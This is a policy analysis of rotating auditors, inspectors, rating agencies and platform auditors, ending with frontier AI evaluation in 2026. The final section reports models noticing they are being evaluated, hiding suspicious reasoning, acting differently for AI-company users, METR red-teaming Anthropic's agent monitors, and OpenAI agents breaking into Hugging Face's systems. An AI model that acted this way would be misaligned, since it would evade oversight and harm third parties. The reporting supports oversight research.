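The United States has considered firm rotation twice since 2002 and kept partner rotation both times. Supporters of that choice think a new partner brings most of the benefit of a new firm without the loss of knowledge. Researchers can test this better with American data than with most, because the US audit regulator records who led each audit and how many hours they worked. Nuclear regulators and banks have a similar problem with their inspectors and loan officers, and also rotate them internally.

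### Why Congress settled for partners

From the 1970s, the American audit profession's own rules required the lead partner on an audit to hand over after at most seven years, with a two-year cooling-off period before returning to the client. Congress cut the limit to five years in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The securities regulator then lengthened the cooling-off period to five years. The same limits apply to the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work from inside the firm.

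Many large audit firms supported the aim but wanted a shorter cooling-off period. Critics replied that a partner could stay involved with the client as its "relationship partner" during a short break and then return to lead the audit.

Congress also heard witnesses argue for and against firm rotation. It left rotation of firms out of the act and asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study it. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) surveyed the 97 audit firms with at least ten public clients and a sample of the thousand largest American companies. Of these, 74 audit firms and about 200 companies replied.

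These companies had kept the same audit firm for 22 years on average. About a tenth had kept theirs for more than 50 years, and the average in that group was over 75. Most of the audit firms and companies said a new firm needs two to three years or more to get to know a large client, and about 79 per cent thought a change of firm raised the risk of a failed audit in the new firm's early years.

GAO also estimated what a forced change would cost in its first year:

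extra cost = (1 + a) × (1 + m + s + u) − 1

Here a is the extra audit work, as a share of a normal year's audit cost. The other three are shares of the first-year fee. The audit firm's extra marketing is m, what the company spends choosing a new firm is s, and the staff time it spends helping that firm settle in is u. In the most common answers, a was 21 to 39 per cent, m was 6 to 11, s was 1 to 14 and u was 11 to 39. The formula gives 1.21 × 1.18 − 1, or 43 per cent, with the low figures and 128 per cent with the high ones. GAO's average across all the answers was 102 per cent, so a change of firm would roughly double the cost of the audit for one year.

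A company would bear this cost only once per term. Under a ten-year limit, at least a tenth of companies would change firm each year, compared with the roughly 3 per cent that already did. The rule would therefore add about 7 per cent to the total cost of audits, which is at the low end of the range that *Competition in the Audit Market* estimated. Audit fees are also a small part of a large company's spending, averaging 0.04 per cent of operating costs in the small selection of large companies that GAO checked. At that rate, a company with operating costs of $5 billion would pay about $2 million a year for its audit, and about another $2 million once a decade to change firms. Cost alone is a weak argument against the rule, and the risk of worse audits matters more.

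On that risk, GAO mostly collected predictions from people who had never worked under firm rotation, and some now look doubtful. About 59 per cent of the audit firms said they would probably move their best staff to other clients near the end of a term. Cameran's fee study later found that departing Italian auditors maintained their effort, measured in hours, in the final year, although hours don't show whether the most experienced people were still doing the work. About 87 per cent of the audit firms expected to pass their higher first-year costs on to clients, but new auditors in Italy and Spain offered discounts instead.

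Supporters of rotation could have made more of one result in the survey. GAO asked how much the wish to keep a client affects the way a partner deals with serious problems in the accounts. Among audit firms, 28 per cent said the pressure was moderate or stronger, as did 33 per cent of companies. Only about 18 per cent of each group thought it would be that strong under firm rotation. Both groups had good reason to understate the pressure, since admitting to it comes close to admitting that some audits are compromised.

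Of the audit firms, 85 per cent thought firm rotation would cost more than it was worth, as did 92 per cent of the companies. Two-thirds of the audit firms said partner rotation already gave enough of a fresh look, and another 27 per cent said partner rotation was less effective than firm rotation but a better choice given the cost. Most of the people GAO interviewed outside the industry, including institutional investors, regulators and consumer groups, agreed that firm rotation should not be required yet.

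GAO concluded that firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to make auditors more independent, and recommended gaining several years' experience with the new act before deciding whether to require it. It noted that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator created by the act, would also provide a fresh look by inspecting a selection of each large firm's audits.

### The second attempt

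The PCAOB reopened the question eight years later, publishing a consultation on firm rotation in August 2011. Its chairman, James Doty, said any serious discussion had to deal with "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". The PCAOB asked whether a limit should apply only to tenures of more than ten years, or only to the audits of the largest companies (PCAOB, 2011).

The PCAOB received more than 650 letters. Ernst & Young counted those posted by January 2012 and found that over 90 per cent opposed rotation, the Journal of Accountancy (2013) reported. Ernst & Young had clients to lose, but anyone could check its count. The result is not surprising, because companies and audit firms write to regulators about rules that will cost them money. The investors who might gain from a slightly better audit are scattered, and few would think it worth writing a letter.

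In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to bar the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The bill's sponsor, Robert Hurt, warned in the Congressional Record (2013) of "serious negative consequences for American businesses, investors, and consumers". The Senate had not taken up the bill by February 2014, when Doty told the securities regulator that the PCAOB was not actively working on a term limit. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project* describes this as official acknowledgement of what had been evident for a while.

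In *How Dead Is Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2014), Dan Goelzer, a former PCAOB board member, suggested that Doty might revive the idea after a major audit failure, and that American policymakers would watch how the European rule turned out. The European results so far give them little reason to reopen the question. As in Spain, the American dispute ended before the country had any evidence from its own forced changes of audit firm, so the decision is better evidence of who lobbied than of whether firm rotation works.

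### What happens when an American partner leaves

Until 2017 American companies did not have to disclose who led their audits, so researchers had to guess when partners changed or rely on small samples from a single audit firm. The PCAOB had the names and gave three researchers access to them, along with audit hours, fees and its own inspection results.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used these records to follow 3,333 clients of the six largest US audit firms from 2008 to 2014. These clients made up 85 per cent of the market by value. The data include 431 changes of audit firm and 3,852 changes of partner, 62 per cent of which happened because the partner's five years were up.

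Their main model, simplified, is:

audit quality = a + b × (partner's year with the client, 1 to 5) + other factors

A negative b would suggest familiarity, and a positive b would suggest learning. The team tried about ten measures of quality, including abnormal accruals, restatements, going-concern opinions, and faults that the PCAOB or the audit firm's own inspectors found.

In the researchers' simplest analysis, abnormal accruals fell as the partner's tenure grew, which suggests that audits improve and that rotation interrupts the improvement. The effect was no longer significant once they controlled for the client's risk and growth and the audit firm's tenure. It shrank further when they compared each company only with itself in other years. Most earlier American studies that found partner tenure mattered could not make that comparison, and the selection problem may explain some of their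 results.

The lack of an effect is fairly convincing because the sample is so large. Gipper and colleagues could have detected a change in total accruals as small as 0.07 per cent of assets for each extra year of partner tenure, whereas Choi's team in South Korea reported differences of around 3 per cent of assets after a change of firm.

The exception was the timing of restatements. In the first two years after a new partner arrived, companies were more likely to announce that earlier accounts had been wrong, but the accounts that the new partner approved were no more likely to need correcting later. A fresh look at the accounts ought to produce this pattern.

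Gipper and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is little support for fresh-look benefits, and they repeat this in the published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. That seems slightly too negative. One significant result among ten could be luck, but a separate study by Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, which identified partners from companies' letters to the securities regulator, found the same result. Restatement announcements are also closer than accruals to what supporters of rotation predict. Still, a benefit this hard to find in nearly 18,000 company-years is probably small.

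Because no lead partner could lawfully serve more than five years, the study also cannot show whether audits would get worse in a partner's eighth or fifteenth year. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline, or that lawsuits, analysts and inspections keep American partners careful anyway. In the first case the rule works, although the data cannot show it, and in the second it makes little difference. The Italian studies had the same problem with year nine.

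Partner rotation takes more work at first, even when audit quality does not fall. Audit hours rose after a new partner arrived and then fell steadily, while fees dropped in the first year and then climbed. The new partner has to learn the client, and the client seems to use the change to bargain for lower fees. Consistent with this, the drop in fees was clear only in cities where several audit firms compete closely.

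*Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation*, by Sharma, Tanyi and Litt (2017), found the opposite effect on fees, which were significantly higher just after a partner rotated. It also found that audit reports came out later. But the study lacked partner names for most companies and assumed that a partner leaves exactly five years after the audit firm is appointed, whereas the PCAOB's records show that more than a third of partner changes come early. Gipper's fee result is therefore more reliable, although later audit reports would fit the extra hours in both studies.

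### A new partner compared with a new firm

The PCAOB data also allow a rough comparison between changing the partner and changing the whole firm. In the first year after a change of firm, fees were much lower and hours much higher than after an ordinary change of partner. The new firm recouped most of the discount and the extra effort over its first five years.

New firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's internal controls, the checks meant to catch errors before the accounts are published. PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find fault with a new firm's work in that first year. So a new firm may both notice more and miss more, which fits what each side in the dispute over rotation has long argued. The selection problem applies here too, because these companies chose to change firms.

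Gipper and colleagues also looked at years when the lead and review partners left together. The effects resembled those of changing firms but were much smaller, and companies were again more likely to announce a restatement in the first year. A legislator who wants a somewhat fresher look without losing the firm's knowledge could require both partners to leave at the same time, but then no senior person with authority over the audit would remember the previous year.

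Audit firms also move some partners before their five years are up. Some of these early departures have ordinary explanations such as retirement or promotion. The unexplained ones tended to follow audits that PCAOB inspectors had criticised or accounts that later needed correcting, so firms apparently remove some partners for poor work. The five-year rule can't do this, since it moves good and bad partners on the same schedule.

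### How much stays with the firm

If hours worked are any guide, an audit firm keeps most of its knowledge of a client when the lead partner rotates off. The typical audit in the PCAOB data took 6,530 hours, of which the lead partner worked 293, or 4.5 per cent, and the review partner 51. The rest of the team can work on the next year's audit and use the previous year's files.

Partners matter more than their hours suggest, because they make the hardest judgements and deal with the finance director. They therefore probably hold more of the soft information that Arruñada describes than a junior who counts stock does. But a successor in the same firm can ask the previous partner for it. In the GAO survey, audit firms taking over a new client saw more value in better access to the previous team and its papers than in additional tests. A new partner from the same firm has that access from the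 first day.

Partners told researchers that, for large clients, firms choose a successor up to two years before the deadline, and that the successor then "shadows" the outgoing partner. Consistent with this, total partner time at larger companies rose in the fifth year, when two partners were presumably involved, and the new lead partner's hours did not clearly jump after the handover. At smaller companies, the extra work came after the change.

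Shadowing preserves the firm's knowledge but may weaken the fresh look. Someone who has spent two years watching a colleague audit a company has heard the explanations and may already accept them. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) raises this possibility and adds that a firm's standard methods push each new partner towards the same tests as the last one. The PCAOB's records could probably show whether old errors come to light less often after a long handover than after an abrupt one.

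The rest of the team also stays, and keeps any friendships it has formed with the client's staff. When GAO asked about rotating audit managers as well as partners, most respondents expected limited or little benefit. Rotating managers would further reduce the familiarity threat, but each additional person who leaves takes some of the firm's knowledge of the client with them, and a firm that replaced the whole team at once would know little more about the client than a competitor would.

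### China and Taiwan

The strongest evidence for partner rotation comes from China. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses confidential data for 2006 to 2010 on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. Most researchers see only the published accounts. The adjustments show when an auditor found a problem and got the company to fix it, which is close to both halves of DeAngelo's definition of quality.

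The extra adjustments came in the departing partner's last year and the successor's first, which suggests that departing partners correct outstanding problems before they leave and that their successors take a fresh look at the accounts.

The Italian data left open whether partner rotation works only because a rival firm will eventually take over. In China, the expected successor was normally a colleague in the same firm, and partners still became stricter. The increase in adjustments could also mean that companies submitted worse drafts in those years, but it is hard to see why they would do so just before their partner's rotation deadline and again just after it.

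Results from Taiwan are less encouraging. *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation, Audit Quality, and Market Perception* (Chi, Huang, Liao and Xie, 2009) compared companies that had to change partner in 2004 under a five-year rule with companies that kept their partners, and with the same companies a year earlier under the old partner. It relied mainly on abnormal accruals and did not find that the forced changes improved audits. Gipper and colleagues list two other studies that used Taiwanese data. Chi and Huang (2005) found that audit quality rose with a partner's tenure and later fell, while Chen, Lin and Lin (2008) found that it rose with tenure.

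Gómez Aguilar and colleagues found that in Spain, a new partner did not change how likely auditors were to warn that a distressed company might fail, even when the audit firm changed too.

The Chinese study deserves more weight than any one of these, because its measure is better. Abnormal accruals would barely change if an auditor made a client correct a few modest errors. But the PCAOB data include several other measures, and they show at most a small benefit. A reasonable reading is that partner rotation helps somewhat where little else disciplines auditors and adds less where lawsuits and inspections already do. None of these studies provides much evidence that rotation does serious harm.

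### Inspectors who work inside what they inspect

A nuclear plant or a bank can't dismiss its government inspector, so rotating inspectors deals almost only with familiarity, although some inspectors may hope for a job with the company later.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They have offices on site, and federal rules entitle them to the same access as regular employees. They walk through the control room, attend meetings and see how the staff deal with small faults that would not appear in a report to the regulator. Working alongside the same people for years could weaken an inspector's objectivity, so the Commission limits an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years.

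The seven-year limit for inspectors is longer than the American limit for audit partners, with good reason. A reactor has thousands of components and its own history of repairs, so an inspector who has just arrived is of limited use. Inspectors also have to move house when they change sites, often to a remote area, and a shorter limit would make the job harder to fill. With two inspectors at a site, the Commission can replace one at a time. Specialists from its regional offices also visit to examine particular systems, and they can notice things that the resident inspectors have got used to.

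The number seems to be a practical judgement. To test it, researchers would have to compare what inspectors find in their second year with what they find in their sixth, and allow for the condition of the plant. Even then, fewer findings could mean that the inspector had stopped noticing problems or that the plant had fixed them.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, has a similar arrangement. It keeps teams of examiners working continuously on the largest banks and normally moves the examiner in charge after five years. Rotation does not deal with job offers from banks, but federal law also makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the government before they can work for a bank they recently supervised.

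Some evidence suggests that bank examiners can quickly become too close to the banks they supervise. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and avoided raising objections, and one supervisor told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks. If that is typical, a five-year limit comes far too late. It would also suggest that the problem lies in what the organisation rewards, so a new examiner from the same office would soon behave like the old one.

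Another study shows how much the organisation can matter. Federal and state regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks in the United States, on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this schedule to compare the two kinds of regulator's ratings of the same banks. Federal regulators lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state regulators did. The study avoids the selection problem because banks could not choose which regulator examined them at a given time.

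If a state regulator is lenient as an institution, perhaps because it has fewer resources or worries more about the local economy, replacing one of its examiners with another will not help. The banks' alternating schedule is a kind of firm rotation in which each organisation returns for every second examination, so neither loses what it has learned. It requires two competent organisations, and it costs little here because both already exist.

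*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites nuclear and bank inspection as precedents for giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI developers. Those precedents also include limits on how long one person stays, and rotating individual evaluators would be one way to copy them.

### Loan officers who expect a successor

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) gives the clearest explanation of why someone would report more honestly just because a colleague is about to take over. It studies loan officers at the Argentine operation of a large international bank. Each officer managed a set of business borrowers and regularly rated how likely they were to repay. The bank used the ratings to decide how much to lend, but an officer who reported that a borrower was in trouble might look as if they had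 managed the account badly.

The bank normally required officers to hand over a borrower after three years, so they could see a likely handover coming. The researchers compared officers' reports when a handover was near with their reports at other times. As the handover approached, the ratings contained more bad news and predicted repayment more accurately. The accuracy matters because officers could have reported more bad news just by being more pessimistic, which would not have helped the bank. The bank's lending also responded more strongly to ratings from officers who expected to hand over the borrower.

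Hertzberg and colleagues explain this by the officer's career. Reporting bad news hurts an officer's prospects, but it hurts them more if a successor discovers the news first. Suppose that admitting a problem costs the officer r, and that having someone else expose it costs h, which is larger. If the chance of exposure is q, the officer does better to report when:

q × h > r

If r is 2 and h is 8 (invented figures), the officer should report once the chance of exposure passes 25 per cent. An officer who will keep the account for years might put that chance at 10 per cent, because the borrower may recover before anyone else looks. If a successor is due in a few months, the chance might be 50 per cent, which makes silence the worse choice even for an officer who is no more honest than before.

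The bank gets this benefit without hiring another organisation. The successor is a colleague with the same employer, files and methods. The incentive comes from the prospect that this colleague will soon look at the borrower and will have no reason to hide what the first person missed. The bank keeps nearly everything it knows, and because the effect appears before the handover, it comes from the person who knows the borrower best. A fresh look would depend on the successor, who knows the borrower least.

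A bank is a favourable case, though, because it loses its own money if a borrower defaults. It therefore wants to hear bad news and will not blame the successor for bringing it. An audit firm may be less keen to hear it, since a new partner who exposes an old error also exposes the firm to blame. In the formula, a successor who is loyal to the firm lowers q. The Chinese adjustments suggest that partners still worry about what a colleague will find, but an adjustment to this year's draft is private, whereas admitting an error in published accounts is public.

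Outside inspection can offset some of that loyalty. The PCAOB inspected about a tenth of the company-years in Gipper's sample and found faults in a third of the audits it examined. If the chance of inspection were the same every year, a partner who served five years would have about a 41 per cent chance of at least one. Inspectors pick riskier audits more often, so the chance is higher for the partners who lead them. The inspectors have no need to protect the audit firm, and the client keeps its auditor and the knowledge that auditor has built up.

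## Credit ratings and online platforms: rotation rules where reviewers are few

Firm rotation works only if another competent firm is free to take over. A large European company that has to leave one of the Big Four can usually choose between two or three others. The EU also has rotation rules for two markets where the choice may be narrower. A 2013 law limits how long a credit rating agency may rate certain complicated securities linked to the same lender. The Digital Services Act of 2022 limits how long an organisation may audit the same very large online platform.

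### Rating agencies and re-securitisations

A credit rating agency gives an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually picks the agency and pays for the rating, so the agency has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor. According to the European Commission's *Alternative tools to external credit ratings* (2016), Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch had 92 per cent of the EU market between them in 2014. The fourth-largest agency, DBRS, had 1.5 per cent.

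The rotation rule covers only re-securitisations. In an ordinary securitisation, a lender pools loans such as mortgages, and investors buy claims on the repayments. The claims come in layers, and the bottom layer takes the first losses. A re-securitisation pools layers from earlier securitisations, and investors buy claims on that new pool.

Suppose a €100 million pool of mortgages has a bottom layer of €10 million, a middle layer of €10 million and a top layer of €80 million. If the mortgages lose 15 per cent of their value, the bottom layer is worthless and the middle layer loses half its value. A re-securitisation made of middle layers like this one would also lose half its value. Most investors cannot work out such risks themselves, so they depend heavily on the rating.

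### Why lawmakers chose this product

The European Commission originally wanted rotation to apply much more widely. Its impact assessment, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of SEC(2011)1354* (2011), listed long tenure among the possible threats to agencies' independence. It also put the three largest agencies' share of the world market above 95 per cent. Most member governments, including Germany's and Spain's, called wide rotation unfeasible because three agencies dominated the market, according to Agence Europe's *Member states relax credit rating agency rotation rule*. The European Parliament's negotiator, Leonardo Domenici, wanted as much rotation as possible, but the governments agreed to it only for re-securitisations, and the final law has the same limited scope.

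The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) gives several reasons for starting with re-securitisations. These had performed worse than other securitisations since the financial crisis, so addressing conflicts of interest seemed most urgent there. Banks raised little of their money this way, so the damage would be limited if the rule went wrong. A few smaller agencies were also building up expertise in the area.

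Lawmakers chose re-securitisations partly because they expected a new agency to have less to catch up on. The risk of an ordinary company bond depends on the company, which an agency gets to know over many years. By contrast, an agency has to analyse each re-securitisation largely from scratch, so a newcomer is at less of a disadvantage.

There was less evidence that long relationships were the problem. The Commission's impact assessment cited a study by He, Qian and Strahan, which found that large issuers of securitisations got better ratings than small issuers of comparable quality. This suggests that agencies favour valuable customers, but they might do so from the first contract. Rotation would reduce the future income an agency could expect from a large customer, but the next agency would find that customer just as attractive.

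### The four-year limit

EU law already required credit rating agencies to rotate their analysts gradually, much as audit firms rotate partners. Lawmakers decided that this rule relied too much on employees resisting their agency's commercial interests. They also worried that companies were reluctant to change agency because investors might take the change as a sign of trouble. Making the change compulsory would remove that stigma, although compulsory rotation may have made opinion shopping easier in South Korea.

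Under the 2013 law, an agency contracted to rate re-securitisations may spend at most four years rating new ones backed by assets from the same originator, which is roughly the lender that made the original loans. A limit tied to the issuer would have been easy to avoid, because the issuer is normally a shell company that exists only for the deal. Parmalat's old auditor stayed on in a similar way.

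When the contract ends, the agency must not take paid work rating the originator's new re-securitisations for as long as the contract lasted, up to four years. This cooling-off period also applies to other agencies in the same group and to agencies linked to it by shareholdings. The agency may still update its ratings of existing re-securitisations for as long as those products last, and may publish unpaid ratings of the originator's new ones.

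The rule is gentler than firm rotation in auditing, because the old agency keeps monitoring the products it has already rated and the new one rates only new products. But if the old agency's ratings were too generous, it can go on defending them for years.

### Two exemptions

A credit rating agency is exempt from rotation if its whole group has fewer than 50 people working on ratings or earns less than €10 million a year from them. Lawmakers hoped rotation would help new agencies enter the market, but saw that a new agency would struggle to grow if it had to give up its first clients after four years. The EU's audit reform gave smaller audit firms no similar exemption.

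The rule is also suspended if at least four agencies each rate more than 10 per cent of the originator's outstanding rated re-securitisations. The reasoning is that such an originator already gets the variety of opinion that rotation is meant to produce.

Suppose there are 40 such products, each with two ratings. Agency A rates all 40, B rates 30, C rates six and D rates four. D's share is exactly 10 per cent, so the exemption does not apply. If D takes over one product from B, its share rises to 12.5 per cent and all four agencies may stay. A can then keep rating every product indefinitely, even though C and D do little of the work. The 10 per cent threshold prevents purely token appointments but does little to weaken a dominant agency.

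The exemption is also an odd fit for a market with few reviewers. It relaxes the rule for an originator that uses many agencies but not for one that uses few, even if that is because only a few competent agencies exist.

It may also be unworkable. The agency has to ask the issuer how many agencies rate products based on the same originator's assets, and what share each one rates. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe objected that the issuer generally has no connection with the originator, which may not know that its loans have ended up in a re-securitisation.

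### How many agencies the rule needs

A separate part of the 2013 law requires at least two independent ratings for every securitisation, including re-securitisations. Together with the cooling-off period, this determines how many agencies the market needs:

agencies needed = ratings per product × (1 + cooling-off period ÷ maximum term)

Maintaining two ratings with a four-year term and a four-year cooling-off period requires four agencies, and maintaining three requires six. Shorter contracts would not reduce these numbers, because the cooling-off period is as long as the contract. If it were half as long, three agencies would be enough for two ratings, provided they left at different times. This calculation gives a minimum, as it assumes that no agency is exempt and that every agency is willing and competent to do the work. The same calculation would apply to AI evaluators.

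The market only just met that minimum. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reviewed the rule in *Competition, choice and conflicts of interest in the credit rating industry* (2015) and found that only four agencies, the big three and DBRS, had ever rated re-securitisations in the EU. If two of them had to leave together, the issuer would have to hire the other two, whatever their price or quality. An issuer that wanted three ratings, which is not unusual, would have only one agency left when those three had to leave. ESMA concluded that there were too few agencies for rotation to work alongside the two-rating requirement.

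### What the official reviews concluded

By the time of that review, no agency had rated a new re-securitisation in the EU since the rule took effect in June 2013. The market had not recovered from the financial crisis, so ESMA had no experience of rotation to assess and had to rely on opinions.

Of the 62 organisations and individuals that responded to its consultation, 30 opposed extending rotation to other kinds of rating and three supported it. The supporters were two small agencies and one company that issues debt. Most of the opponents were issuers, who would have to pay for the changes. Six investors or investor associations also opposed the extension, and none supported it. Their opposition carries more weight because the rule is meant to protect investors, but they were still predicting effects that nobody had seen.

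Opponents of rotation said first ratings take a lot of time and money, and doubted that rotation would increase competition. One agency argued that agencies would have less reason to build a good record if they were going to lose the client anyway. Many respondents feared that ratings would jump whenever a new agency with a different method took over, even if the borrower's finances had not changed.

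This last objection is partly to an intended effect of the rule, because lawmakers wanted investors to hear different opinions. But a change of rating can force some investors to sell, so a jump caused only by a difference in method could do real harm. The problem is smaller for re-securitisations, since the old agency can keep updating its earlier ratings. Extending the rule to company bonds would require a similar arrangement.

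ESMA also rejected a requirement for the old agency to give its successor a handover file, because the file might bias the new agency, breach confidentiality and reveal a competitor's methods. The EU's audit rules do require one. One issuer suggested a reasonable compromise, in which the issuer would put the facts on a portal open to every agency it appoints. That would shorten the new agency's learning curve without showing it the old agency's conclusions.

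In October 2016, the European Commission agreed that there were too few rating agencies and called extending the rotation rule to other products "premature". It expected the rating market to remain highly concentrated for the foreseeable future.

The two-rating requirement had at least been in use. ESMA found that it had changed little because most issuers already bought two ratings, although one issuer reported having to buy an extra rating for about €70,000. The European Commission was more positive, noting that small agencies had begun to rate securitisations. Like a joint audit, a second rating adds another opinion without requiring any agency to leave, but the issuer chooses both agencies.

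The market that the rotation rule covers has since nearly disappeared. For contracts already in place when the rule took effect, the four years ran from 20 June 2013, so no agency could have reached the limit before June 2017. The EU then banned most re-securitisations issued from 1 January 2019. The text of the ban, which ESMA publishes, lets regulators permit exceptions for purposes such as winding up a failing bank or protecting investors in bad loans. The rule may never have forced a change of agency, and neither review found evidence that it made ratings better or worse.

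### Ten years for platform auditors

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content. Article 37 makes them pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.

An organisation may not carry out this audit if it has already done so for the same company for more than ten consecutive years. In the 12 months before the audit, it must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. Its fee cannot depend on the result.

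Article 37 has no exemption for small auditors, does not adjust the limit to the number of auditors available, and sets no cooling-off period before a rotated auditor may return. As worded, a single year's break might restart the count, unless the Commission or a court reads the article more strictly. Two auditors could then split a platform's audits between them for decades, with one doing only one audit in every eleven.

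The first platforms had to comply from late August 2023, and their first audit reports came out in late 2024. An auditor that has served since the start will not reach the ten-year limit until 2033.

The Big Four did most of the first audits. EY audited Google's services, Facebook and Instagram, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. But FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a small company that specialises in assessing AI systems, audited Wikipedia. Smaller organisations can evidently win this work, at least for some platforms.

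Nobody had experience of these audits when the law passed. The work requires knowledge of auditing, recommendation algorithms and content moderation, and few organisations have all three. The Commission's detailed audit rules ease the shortage by letting several organisations, including subcontractors, carry out an audit together. This may bring in more specialists than rotation would, much as joint audits helped smaller accounting firms enter the market.

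### Adjusting to the market or waiting for one

The rating rule is meant to adjust to the number of reviewers. It sets a short limit, with exemptions meant to prevent harm where agencies are small or an originator already uses several. The Digital Services Act instead sets a limit long enough for other auditors to learn the work before anyone has to leave. A long term also makes the work more attractive to a new auditor, which can spread the cost of learning about a platform over up to ten audits.

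The long limit is the safer choice when nobody knows how many competent reviewers there will be. By the formula above, a platform that needs one auditor at a time would need only two in total, even if the law added a four-year cooling-off period. A four-year limit would have forced platforms to start changing auditors as early as 2027, when few organisations will have completed more than three or four of these audits.

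However, a distant deadline alone does not create competitors. A platform that is happy with its auditor has little reason to try another before 2033, and by then the first auditor will have ten years of client-specific knowledge that its rivals lack. Ten-year limits on company auditors did little to reduce the Big Four's dominance of that market. Judging by Spain's nine-year limit, the deadline is also unlikely to make platform auditors much stricter in the meantime.

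Lawmakers could also repeal the limit before it forces any change, as Spain did with its limit. The Commission must evaluate the Digital Services Act by November 2027 and every five years after that, so two evaluations are due before the limit can bind. Neither can measure the effects of a forced change, but the Commission could use them to count how many organisations have completed a platform audit to a good standard, and how many of those would be free to take on another platform in 2033.

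## Frontier AI testing in 2026: who does it and on what terms

Evaluators of frontier AI models are scarce, as platform auditors are, but none of the main rules that apply to them limits how long they can work with the same developer. An evaluator is a separate organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. Until 2026, evaluators did nearly all this work from outside the company. Developers are now starting to let them work inside, so they have more to learn about each company and more chance to become friendly with its staff.

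### Testing from outside

Most evaluators send requests to a model through the same kind of interface that business customers use. The developer gives them access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, often shortly before release. The evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding a fault in a large program, and score the results.

Test results depend on which version of a model the testers get. The version that customers use refuses many dangerous requests, so a test of it measures its refusals as well as its abilities. Charnock and colleagues note that two non-profits, METR and SecureBio, have tested variants without these safeguards, which gives a better idea of what a model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. METR has also tested developers' most advanced internal models.

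This kind of testing reveals little about the company, though it reveals a lot about the model. The evaluator can't see how the developer uses the model in its own research, whether anyone is watching its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), or what happened during training. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 model. During one stage of its training, the rate at which its written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. Models can also learn during training to keep suspicious reasoning out of what they write, so someone who tests only the finished version may find no trace of it.

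Some models also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks and varied only the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect. This is less of a problem for financial auditors, because a finance department may act more carefully during their visit, but its records cover the whole year.

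### Working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get roughly the access an employee has to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these assessments cover at least three subjects. The first is how the company monitors its own agents. Evaluators could run agent activity through the live monitoring system to see what it catches, then check how quickly someone reviews the alerts. The second is whether agents can escape the closed environments meant to contain them. The third is whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Evaluators could examine this by looking at checkpoints throughout training and by asking technical staff whether current methods will still work in three, six and twelve months.

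Much of this requires knowledge specific to one client. Knowing how Anthropic routes its agents' activity to different monitors, for example, is of little use at OpenAI. Tests that an evaluator runs through an interface, however, carry over fairly well from one company's model to another's.

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic, and METR published an account of it on 26 March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking in order to test) part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should make several checks on which activity the monitors see and how accurately they judge it, and the exercise covered most of these. METR's account does not mention any check of how Anthropic's staff handle the monitors' alerts.

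The second followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The team consisted of two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August.

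They had planned to spend two. The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages that the agents had posted on a shared board, far more than three people could read. So the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

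OpenAI also set the scope, asking the team to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's own technical report covered what happened before and after. The restriction had some justification, since many of the key events took place that week, but an investigator would normally want to choose the dates.

Both assessments were tiny by the standards of financial auditing. Assuming eight-hour days and a five-day week, METR's employee spent 120 hours at Anthropic and the team of three spent at most 144 hours at OpenAI, for a total of at most 264. The typical American audit in the PCAOB's records took about 25 times as long. This comparison understates the evaluators' effort, because they also worked off site and their AI agents did a great deal of work. But client-specific knowledge and friendships come mainly from time inside a company, and evaluators have so far had very little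 of it.

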